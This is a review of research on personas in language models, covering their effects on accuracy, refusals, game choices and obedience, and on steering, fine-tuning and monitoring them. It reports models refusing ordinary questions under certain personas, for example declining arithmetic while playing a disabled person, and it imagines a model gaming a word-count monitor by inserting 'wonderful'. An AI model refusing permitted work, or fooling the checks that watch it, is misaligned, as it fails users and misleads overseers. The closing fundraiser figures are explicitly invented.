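| Category | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Extraction of information | +0.65 |
| Science and technology | +0.60 |
| Mathematics | −0.10 |
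| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

Writing, role-play and reasoning also improved. The paper's explanation is that models learn facts in their initial training on large amounts of text, and extra instructions can interfere with recalling them. This doesn't fully fit the results, because scores rose on science questions, which also require facts. Expert personas may also mainly improve presentation. Another model usually grades MT-Bench answers, and it may give higher marks to replies that sound expert. A confident tone doesn't help on MMLU, where each question has one correct letter.

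Personas lower accuracy more easily than they raise it because a role can keep a model from using its knowledge but can't add to that knowledge. An expert role can help only if it gets the model to use knowledge it otherwise would not.

None of these tests used the authority trait from the Delft experiments. Expert roles are the nearest equivalent, and the results for them suggest that a more commanding fundraiser would be no more likely to get its facts right.

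### When an irrelevant identity changes the answer

Failing a physics question is consistent with a toddler persona, but it is harder to justify a model getting worse at arithmetic because its prompt mentions a disability or a race.

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta et al., 2023) tested whether personas affect reasoning, using 19 personas from five social and demographic groups and 24 sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. The models tested were GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-2-70b-chat and two versions of GPT-3.5. The paper reports that the models had deep-rooted biases against various groups. Luz de Araujo and Roth cite its finding that models scored lower on reasoning tasks when given personas such as "black person".

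Some of those losses came from refusals. In one case, a model playing a physically disabled person apologised and said it was "unable to perform mathematical calculations". A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a persona can lower a model's score without making its reasoning worse. Both are failures for the user, but to distinguish refusals from worse reasoning, researchers have to report accuracy separately for the questions the model agreed to answer.

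In their own tests, Luz de Araujo and Roth found that MMLU scores, averaged across models, rose with the persona's level of education, as expected if the models were playing the persona well. But scores were also higher for "man" and "woman" than for "transgender person" and "nonbinary person", although gender has no bearing on the questions.

### Refusals and willingness to commit

How often GPT-4 refused to answer depended heavily on its persona. On questionnaires about social attitudes, it refused 22.82% of the time as the socialist Rosa Luxemburg and 97.85% of the time as the Austrian politician Jörg Haider. It usually explained that it couldn't answer as a real person, although both personas were real people.

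Refusal rates also differed between personas with nearly the same meaning. GPT-4 was three times as likely to refuse with the persona "homosexual person" as with "gay person", and five times as likely with "black person" as with "african-american person". Replacing one word in a persona with a synonym may therefore make a chatbot decline many more questions.

Personas also affected how readily GPT-3.5 committed to an answer. Half of BBQ's questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown". The share of "unknown" answers differed by up to 45.67 percentage points between GPT-3.5's personas, compared with 9.19 points for GPT-4, which chose "unknown" too often under every persona. These results show that a persona can affect how cautious a model is, as well as how cautious it sounds. The personas were identities and occupations, though, not traits such as "authoritative",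 so the results don't show whether a commanding persona makes a model overconfident.

### From attitudes to judgments

Luz de Araujo and Roth also checked whether models acted on the attitudes they expressed under a persona. Under each persona, a model answered questionnaires on seven attitudes, including empathy, altruism and racist beliefs. It then rated how offensive and how racist 626 tweets were, as people had done in an earlier study.

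The personas changed the models' attitudes, but not across the full range of the scale. Scores for racist beliefs rarely rose much above 3 out of 5, with a few exceptions, such as GPT-3.5's score of 4.61 when playing Benito Mussolini.

In most models, attitudes and ratings were linked in ways similar to those found in people. For example, personas that saw more harm in hate speech usually gave higher offensiveness ratings to tweets targeting Black people. This is evidence that a persona can affect related judgments as well as questionnaire answers.

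However, most models' personas did not make a distinction that people made. People with more racist beliefs rated tweets targeting Black people as less offensive, but tweets written in African-American English as more offensive. Rating a tweet from 1 to 5 also resembles filling in a questionnaire, so it is a fairly easy test of whether an attitude affects behaviour.

### GPT-3.5 in money games

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested choices that have consequences within a game. They gave 15 role prompts, in five groups, to three snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The competitive roles included "a ruthless equities trader who prioritizes personal gain", and the altruistic ones included "a selfless philanthropist". The control prompts were "helpful assistant", "participant in a psychology experiment" and a blank prompt.

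In the dictator game, the model decides how much of a sum of money to give a partner, who has no say. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $5, and if both defect, each gets $3. If only one defects, the defector gets $7 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more in a single round, whatever the partner does, but two players who keep cooperating earn more than two who keep defecting. The model played six rounds against a simulated partner.

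The table shows the average level of giving or cooperation, from 0 to 1.

| Role | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Cooperative | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Control | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Selfish | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Competitive | 0.03 | 0.34 |

The roles clearly changed what GPT-3.5 did. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in about two more rounds out of six when given an altruistic role than when given a competitive one, a gap of 0.9 standard deviations. In the dictator game, the gap was about 1.9 standard deviations. The role probably has more influence there because the dictator game is a single choice with no opponent, while in the prisoner's dilemma the partner's moves also matter.

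The roles also changed how GPT-3.5 responded to its partner's moves, so they affected its decisions and not only its wording. Some partners opened with either cooperation or defection and then copied the model's previous move. On the June 2023 snapshot, opening with cooperation instead of defection multiplied the odds that the model would cooperate by about 6.8 in cooperative roles but by only 2.2 in competitive ones.

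However, the prompts almost specified what the model should do. A trader who "prioritizes personal gain" has an obvious choice in the dictator game, and the rules of both games included an instruction to make decisions consistent with the role. The rules also gave earning money as the object, which the model partly ignored in altruistic roles. Phelps and Russell did not run the games without the instruction to stay in role, so nobody knows how much of the effect depends on it.

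Even with such direct prompts, the details were hard to predict. Competitive roles cooperated less than selfish ones, which the researchers had expected to cooperate least. The researchers also expected selfish roles to treat every partner the same way. They did in the November 2023 snapshot, but in the two older snapshots they cooperated more with cooperative partners.

In some games GPT-3.5 refused to play or gave an invalid choice, and Phelps and Russell left those games out of their averages. Based on the number of prisoner's dilemma games in each group, about 4% were missing for cooperative roles, 14% for competitive roles and 15% for the control prompts. Too few games were missing to explain the large differences between roles.

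Earlier work that Phelps and Russell describe suggests that the model matters as much as the prompt. Horton gave GPT-3 models instructions such as "You only care about your own payoff", which had the expected effect on newer versions but none on older ones. Lorè and Heydari varied the setting of several games, for example by making the players friends or business rivals. The setting affected GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 mostly followed the logic of the game regardless of the setting.

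### Personality traits in the ultimatum game and the Milgram experiment

The roles in the money games described goals, whereas Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, used broader personality traits that don't mention money or obedience. They set each trait to one of nine strengths using Serapio-García and colleagues' adjective method.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other can accept or block the deal. The models took the second player's role, with 50 runs for each offer and trait level. More agreeable personas accepted more low offers, as more agreeable people do. More open personas accepted fewer on every model tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, although more open people tend to accept more.

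GPT-4 was the only model whose behaviour changed steadily with the strength of each trait. With the others, asking for slightly more of a trait sometimes moved the decision in the wrong direction, so a developer couldn't rely on the nine levels for fine adjustments.

The Milgram experiment tests obedience by having an experimenter order a "teacher" to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. Zakazov and colleagues had GPT-4o write the teacher's actions as a story, and used a model to judge whether the teacher had obeyed. This table shows the average shock level at which the teacher stopped, over 50 runs per persona.

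| Teacher's personality | Average final level |
|---|---|
| No personality given | 29.4 |
| Least agreeable | 33.9 |
| Most agreeable | 5.5 |
| Least conscientious | 28.5 |
| Most conscientious | 29.2 |

Every highly agreeable GPT-4o teacher stopped before 315 volts, the point at which the learner pounds on the walls. The result held when the researchers reworded the introduction, with averages of 35.3 for the least agreeable teachers and 7.1 for the most agreeable. Conscientiousness made no significant difference.

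In human studies, more agreeable and more conscientious people tend to give stronger shocks, perhaps because they find it harder to defy the experimenter. Zakazov and colleagues therefore count the GPT-4o results as a failure. They suggest that GPT-4o treated agreeableness roughly as a measure of how good or evil the teacher was. Their verdict is right for a researcher who wants to simulate people, but a developer who asks for a kind chatbot would probably be pleased that it stops hurting someone.

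The story format also limits what we can conclude from the result. GPT-4o was writing about a character called "The Teacher", so it may have been predicting what an agreeable character would do. It might choose differently as an agent with access to real controls.

### Openness and risk-taking in GPT-4o

Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, tested whether traits affect how models value gambles. They asked the model for the smallest certain sum it would accept instead of a gamble, such as a 90% chance of $100. This gamble pays $90 on average, so a model that accepts less than $90 is avoiding risk.

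To summarise the answers, they used a standard model from behavioural economics in which a gain of *x* dollars has a subjective value of

v(x) = x^α

If α is 1, every extra dollar counts the same, while an α below 1 means each extra dollar counts for less, which makes certain money more attractive. If we ignore the part of the theory that deals with misjudged probabilities, the certain sum worth as much as this gamble is 100 × 0.9^(1/α) dollars. That is $90 when α is 1, $81 when α is 0.5 and about $95 when α is 2.

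Without a persona, GPT-4o's α was 0.99, almost risk-neutral. When the researchers set its openness to different levels, α rose with openness (a rank correlation of 0.52), as it does in people. The other four Big Five traits had no significant effect on α. The prompt could make GPT-4o more cautious than usual, but even the highest level of openness did not make it risk-seeking for gains.

The same instruction had no significant effect on GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o mini, and on two Gemini models higher openness lowered α. The GPT-4o result may also have a simpler explanation. These prompts include the adjectives "intelligent" and "unintelligent", which usually belong to openness, so GPT-4o may have undervalued gambles at low openness partly because it was imitating someone bad at arithmetic.

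### Acting careless on a test

Personality prompts can also change scores on ordinary tests. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4.1 and several other models to show high, medium or low levels of each Big Five trait.

Low conscientiousness reduced scores the most, by 20 to 40 percentage points on tests of ethics, truthfulness and related qualities, and also lowered MMLU scores substantially. High conscientiousness had a much smaller benefit, raising GPT-4.1's score on questions about moral duties by 3.5 points. High extraversion lowered GPT-4.1's TruthfulQA score by 4.6 points but had little effect on MMLU.

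The prompt's wording explains much of this. It told the model to be "extremely lazy" and "extremely careless", among other things, and to respond to match that description, which wrong answers do well. The model presumably kept its knowledge and would have done better without the persona.

When Fitz and colleagues combined low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high neuroticism, MMLU scores fell by less than 3 points, although the prompt still asked for a careless persona. Conscientiousness also lost much of its effect on questionnaires when Serapio-García and colleagues set several traits at once. The small drop in MMLU scores is harder to explain than the other results, but perhaps the model gave each trait less weight, or acted out the hostile traits at the expense of the careless one.

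To define personas that reason analytically or emotionally, some researchers use the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people by four pairs of traits, including "thinking" or "feeling". It is a weak foundation for a persona. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* (Tshimula, Galekwa and Chikhaoui, 2026) cites research in which only 47% of people got the same full type when they retook the test after five weeks. A model that describes itself as a "thinking" type also doesn't necessarily reason better.

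### Why *The Personality Illusion* found so little

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) reached the much more sceptical conclusion that personas change how models describe themselves but have little or no consistent effect on what they do. It tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, with two personas.

Researchers tested the agreeable persona for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. They gave the model a moral dilemma, then presented it again with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer. To test the self-regulated persona, described as having self-control, they had the model play a card game in which turning over more of the 32 cards increases both the reward and the risk.

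The researchers then used logistic regression to test how well a score predicted whether the prompt had included the persona. In one comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had by about 52 (e^β, with β = 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy barely changed the odds (β = 0.03). Risk-taking in the card game did not reliably indicate the self-regulated persona either.

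The 0.03 is only one of several results from Han and colleagues, who tried three ways of writing the persona. β for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, with at least one result highly significant (p < 0.001). A β of 0.32 multiplies the odds by about 1.4, which is a small effect but not zero.

The analysis also pooled models ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Averaging could have hidden a strong effect on GPT-4o if small models didn't respond, or responded in the opposite direction. The experiment is good evidence that a questionnaire can't replace a test of behaviour, but weaker evidence that a persona has no effect on a particular model's decisions.

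The choice of tasks also matters, because in both tests the persona didn't determine what the model should choose. An agreeable person may give in to a user to avoid conflict, but may also stick to a moral answer out of concern for the people in the dilemma. Likewise, a person can't work out from the description "self-controlled" how many cards to turn over.

### When does a prompt reach a decision?

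A prompt may change decisions when it names the behaviour, but only wording when it names an abstract trait. The clearest support is that GPT-3.5 kept nearly all the money in the money games when its role was to pursue personal gain, while *The Personality Illusion* found that an agreeable persona had little effect on sycophancy.

But the rule fails elsewhere. The abstract trait "agreeable" had a very large effect on GPT-4o in the Milgram experiment. Openness changed how GPT-4o valued gambles, and low conscientiousness changed test answers. The style of prompt can't explain the conflict either, because Han and colleagues took one of their three prompting methods from Serapio-García and colleagues, and Zakazov and colleagues used adjectives from the same source.

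Whether the prompt's wording clearly favours one of the available choices seems to matter more. A model playing a kind teacher stops giving shocks, and one playing a careless student gets answers wrong. When the link is less obvious, as between openness and a low offer in the ultimatum game, the prompt may still change the decision, but not necessarily in the direction a psychologist would expect. A persona also can't give the model knowledge it doesn't have.

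This explanation fits most of the results, but it was developed after they were known, so it needs a separate test. The existing studies can't provide one because they differ in too many other ways, including which models they used and whether they explicitly told the model to act in character during the task.

A fairer test would use one model and one game, such as the dictator game. Half the prompts could name a behaviour ("you share what you have equally") and half a trait ("you are extremely agreeable"). Half of each group would also tell the model to make decisions in character. If the trait worked as well as the named behaviour once that instruction was added, its abstractness would not be the main obstacle. If the trait still had little effect, the idea that traits are too abstract to change decisions would have much better support than it does now.

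## What makes persona control tighter, and how can it be checked?

Repeating the persona during a conversation makes it fade about a third more slowly, and training a model on personality-labelled dialogue can make its traits slightly more extreme than prompting does. Neither result covers combinations of traits that readers find hard to recognise, such as an optimistic and submissive fundraiser, so a developer still has to test the finished prompt.

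Which remedies developers can use depends on their access to the model. *Vibe Check* (2025) points out that most chatbots run on closed models through an API, so developers can't change the parameters and rely mainly on prompting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closed models of this kind.

### Several words for one trait

Gu and colleagues ended their 2023 paper with three proposals, none of which they tested. The simplest was to call a chatbot "optimistic, positive, and hopeful" instead of just "optimistic". They hypothesised that the added synonyms would give the trait more weight and make it last longer.

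Describing a trait with three adjectives could work better than using one because each word makes a slightly different set of continuations more likely, and the effects may add up where those sets overlap. Serapio-García and colleagues built their trait prompts from 104 adjectives, starting with a psychologist's list of 70, and those prompts shifted questionnaire scores substantially. Lists of adjectives can therefore work, but showing that three words work better than one would require testing the same trait with lists of different lengths.

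Synonyms also add their own meanings. If a developer expands "authoritative" to "authoritative, confident, expert", the model may cite more statistics, because experts do, and readers may then notice the reasoning style more than the dominance.

An adjective's effect can also depend on the sentence around it. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) estimated how single adjectives influenced five models using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among its contributing factors. Moving an adjective from a plain instruction into a persona ("an extremely academic expert", for instance) reversed the direction of its effect in 9 of 25 combinations of adjective and model. Some of these effects were tiny, so a reversal could mean little. Still, a synonym that helped in one prompt may not help in another.

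### Repeating the persona

The second Delft proposal was to repeat the persona text at intervals during the conversation. Leins and colleagues tested this on their simulated students with attention problems. At chosen points, a program inserted the complete persona text, introduced as a reminder, just before the model wrote its next reply. The chat partner never saw the reminder, and the program removed it afterwards so that reminders didn't pile up.

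With these reminders, the symptom score still fell by roughly 1.5 points at each later rating, compared with 2.4 without them. A developer can expect reminders to make a persona last longer, but not to keep it constant.

The reminder's content may matter less than it seems. *ContextEcho* tested a short exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded a coding agent of its identity and showed it one correctly formatted answer. The agents' compliance with four other formats rose by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo with the same structure and no persona raised it just as much. That test measured formatting, so the persona itself may still affect manner. Researchers could check by comparing a reminder that Robin is optimistic with an equally long message about the charity's opening hours.

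### Monitoring word counts

In the third proposal, a program would run LIWC during the conversation and nudge the model whenever the reply scores moved away from the intended persona. Short replies make this difficult, because GPT-4's optimistic and pessimistic personas differed by only about one positive word per reply.

Suppose optimists average three positive words per reply and pessimists two, with ordinary random variation. A monitor that treats three or more positive words as optimistic would classify single replies correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding up the words across ten replies would raise that to about 84%, but a ten-turn conversation would be over by then.

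A model that reads the text for meaning may need fewer replies. In one version of their experiment, Leins and colleagues used model ratings to decide when to step in, with each conversation's rating after four messages as the reference point. This trigger can catch a persona that fades, but it is less useful for one that was wrong from the start, because the reference point will be wrong too.

With any scorer, the model may learn to score well without changing how it comes across. For example, a model playing a fundraiser can respond to a low positive-word score by adding "wonderful" to a gloomy reply.

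### Rules about words

The 2026 Delft prompts went beyond synonyms and specified which words GPT-4o should use. GPT-4o followed the rules about saying "I" and citing statistics, but it didn't follow the rule about articles and prepositions, and it didn't reliably follow the one about "we".

The rules that worked concern things a writer can choose to include. The number of articles and prepositions depends mostly on a sentence's grammar, so a model has no obvious way to add more without rewriting everything. People who speak for a charity tend to say "we" whatever their persona, and a test based on eight persona averages could easily have missed a moderate difference in how often they say it.

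Some rules also conflicted. Genç and colleagues published the full prompt for the submissive, emotional pessimist, which banned "you" and "your" but required the fundraiser to ask for help and permission and defer to the user's judgment. It also asked the character to explain the impact donations can make while believing they wouldn't matter. A model can't fully follow such a prompt, so developers should look for contradictions before attributing failures to the model.

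A model can follow a rule without creating the intended impression. GPT-4o followed the rule about "I", but only about a quarter of people recognised the submissive optimists as submissive. Genç and colleagues concluded that linguistic cues are "not reliable enough to work on their own". They give the example of "we", which is common in authoritative speech but doesn't make a speaker authoritative.

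Rules about what the fundraiser does, such as "Ask permission before you mention money", might work better than rules about pronouns because a donor would notice the behavior. The 2026 prompts contained both kinds of rule, along with general descriptions of each trait, and the researchers did not test them separately.

### Re-prompting from a running score

A program can also rewrite the persona as the conversation develops. Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, built such a system to train medical staff with a difficult virtual patient. It has two five-level scales, dominance and warmth, which give 25 possible personas. Each level has a short description, and the program puts the two current ones into the system message.

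After each message from the user, a model scores how dominant and warm the user was. On each scale, the program then calculates the probability of moving the patient to each level:

P(next level) = 0.1 × default + 0.5 × current + 0.3 × history + 0.1 × user

Each term is a set of probabilities over the five levels. "Default" favours the patient's starting level, "current" favours its present level, "history" carries over earlier probabilities, and "user" reflects the other person's behaviour. A patient still at its starting level therefore has at least a 60% chance of staying there, so one friendly message is unlikely to change its level.

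Forty people tried to arrange an appointment with the patient, which started out dominant and uncooperative. As they treated the patient warmly, the program moved it towards warmer levels. In some longer conversations, frustrated users became more forceful and the patient occasionally returned to its dominant default.

Pielage and colleagues report no comparison with a fixed prompt. GPT-4.1, which wrote the replies, might have softened towards friendly users even if the prompt had stayed the same. The published curves also show the levels the program chose, not how people perceived the patient.

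The scoring was also weak, especially for dominance. The researchers compared several models' scores for 109 German messages with the median rating of three psychology experts. GPT-4.1 mini, which they used in the user study, exactly matched the experts' dominance rating for 7–10% of messages, depending on the prompt. Random guessing on a scale from 0 to 10 would match about 9%. GPT-4.1 mini did better on warmth, matching 23–29% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B matched 30% of the dominance ratings. The experts agreed only moderately with each other.

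A developer could adapt the method to keep a persona consistent by scoring the chatbot's own replies and strengthening the instruction when they drift. But the program can't correct dominance if it can't measure it, and people also found dominance the hardest of the Delft traits to recognise.

### Fine-tuning on personality-labelled dialogue

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so that a trait depends less on the wording of a prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BIG5-CHAT*, trained models on 100,000 short dialogues. (This is a different team from the ones behind UPLex and the study of attention decay.) They started with 846,304 Facebook posts whose authors had taken a Big Five test, and trained a small "expert" model on each trait. When the main model wrote a line of dialogue, the expert adjusted its scores for each possible next token:

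combined score = main model's score + γ × expert's score

A larger γ gives the expert more influence. For each of 10,000 situations, this method produced one reply at the high end and one at the low end of every trait. The researchers then trained two sizes of LLaMA-3 on these replies, using either supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply over another. For DPO, the rejected reply came from the opposite end of the same trait.

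The table compares the results with those from an ordinary trait instruction. It shows the gap between the average scores for high and low settings on two personality questionnaires. The largest possible gap is 4.

| Model and questionnaire | Prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, Big Five Inventory | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 70B, IPIP-NEO | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 8B, Big Five Inventory | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
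| 8B, IPIP-NEO | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training outperforms prompting, but the advantage is small and disappears in the last row. Prompting had already brought the larger model close to the ends of the scale. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that prompting outperformed the alternatives on a personality questionnaire.

Fine-tuning had a clearer benefit for accuracy. Across tests of social, mathematical and other reasoning, the 70B model averaged 54.5 with no persona, about 50 with prompted personas and about 60 after supervised fine-tuning. When it played an unconscientious person, it scored 32.1 in mathematics with a prompt and 62.5 with fine-tuning. Perhaps the dialogues taught it to treat carelessness as a way of talking, while the prompt alone made it answer the test carelessly. DPO did not have the same benefit, and its averages ranged from 48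 to 53.

The overall gain from supervised fine-tuning appeared at both ends of every trait, so it shouldn't be credited to personality. The researchers trained one trait at a time on single exchanges, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning would keep optimism from masking submissiveness, or whether the persona would last through a conversation.

### Steering a model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model writes. Researchers run the model with prompts that produce a trait and with neutral prompts, average the activations in each case and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, *v*. They then add it to the model's activations, *h*:

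h′ = h + αv

The strength, α, works like a dial. A positive value increases the trait and a negative one reduces it.

To steer a model's activations, a developer has to read and change them during the calculation, which in practice means running the model from its weights, the learned numbers that define it. OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and its API returned the models' output but not their activations. A provider can offer fine-tuning while keeping the weights private, but outsiders can steer activations only if the provider builds a way to do it.

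Steering a model too strongly can make its text incoherent. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two open-weight models towards and away from six personas, such as "humorous" and "passionate". Coherence collapsed fastest when they amplified a trait. For five of the six personas, scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, barely changed even when the writing no longer made sense, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

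The same researchers found that steering just three attention heads in one layer reduced the loss of coherence. For the humorous persona on Qwen2.5-7B, the highest average trait score they could reach while keeping the text coherent was 60.7 out of 100, up from 17.8 with the usual method of steering a whole layer's combined output. Steering the three heads gave the best trade-off between trait strength and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons.

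Steering makes some traits more visible than others. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, adjusted smaller components of the activations and asked people to pick the steered text from a pair. People clearly succeeded 98% of the time for conscientiousness but only 30% for openness. The researchers steered each trait separately and expect that changing one may affect the others. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, raised and lowered all five traits while keeping replies usable, but the changes improved performance on some social tasks and worsened it on others.

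Steering several traits at once may bring back the interference that occurs when prompts combine traits. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a finding that the steering directions for the Big Five are not independent. If the directions for two traits have a cosine similarity of 0.3, for example, moving the model 10 units along one also moves it 3 units along the other.

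Steering can work better than prompting when each is used alone, but a prompt that calls for a different trait can override it. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the best method that steered every layer expressed traits more strongly than prompting did on all three models tested. But *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode its steering vectors. A developer who steers a model towards optimism should therefore remove any gloomy instructions from its prompt.

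### A test for a persona prompt

A developer can check any of these remedies with the same procedure:

1. Write down what each instruction should change, in which direction and by how much, before generating any replies. Record the prompt, model snapshot and temperature.
2. Run every combination of the traits, plus a baseline with the same task and no persona.
3. Start many fresh sessions for each condition, alternating between conditions, and use the kinds of questions that customers will ask.
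4. Show the conversations to readers who don't know which instruction produced them. Let them answer "neither" or "not sure".
5. Repeat the test whenever the model version changes.

A baseline with no assigned personality shows how much of a trait the model expresses without being told to. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) included such a baseline and found that naming a trait raised openness and neuroticism clearly but had less effect on conscientiousness and agreeableness.

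Fresh sessions matter because replies within a session resemble each other. *Imperfectly Imperfect* handles a similar problem by calculating its margins of error from whole personas instead of single answers, and a developer can do the same with whole sessions. Showing each reader one conversation, and using each conversation only once, is even simpler.

### Testing an optimistic, submissive fundraiser

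Suppose the river charity wants Robin to be optimistic and submissive, and decides in advance that at least 80% of readers should recognise each trait. Two traits give four personas, and the baseline makes five conditions. With 50 sessions per condition and one reader per session, the test needs 250 conversations and 250 readers. These results are invented:

| Condition | Called optimistic | Called submissive |
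|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, submissive | 94% | 30% |
| Optimistic, authoritative | 92% | 14% |
| Pessimistic, submissive | 8% | 66% |
| Pessimistic, authoritative | 18% | 10% |
| No persona | 80% | 20% |

Robin passes the check for optimism, but the optimistic instruction had only a small effect. Readers called the fundraiser optimistic 80% of the time with no persona and an average of 93% of the time with the optimistic instruction. The pessimistic instruction had a much larger effect, lowering the rate to an average of 13%.

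Robin fails on submissiveness. Changing "authoritative" to "submissive" adds 56 percentage points for pessimists but only 16 for optimists. The 40-point difference has a standard error of about 11, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The charity could now replace "submissive" with specific behaviour, such as apologising for asking and letting the donor change the subject. If it tries several versions, it should test the best one again with new sessions and readers. If ten versions all have a true recognition rate of 60% and each is tested with 50 readers, the best will score about 71% on average, just by luck.

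Suppose the final version scores 82%, and the charity then moves to a new model, where the same prompt scores 70%. With 50 readers per model, that 12-point difference has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so it could easily be chance. Detecting a true drop of that size four times out of five would take about 195 readers per model. The charity should also analyse both models together and test whether the instruction's effect differs between them, as *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (2026) does for the word counts of caregiving chatbots. If it keeps the old conversations, it can mix them with the new ones and have the same group of readers judge both, so that a change in the readers isn't mistaken for a change in the model.
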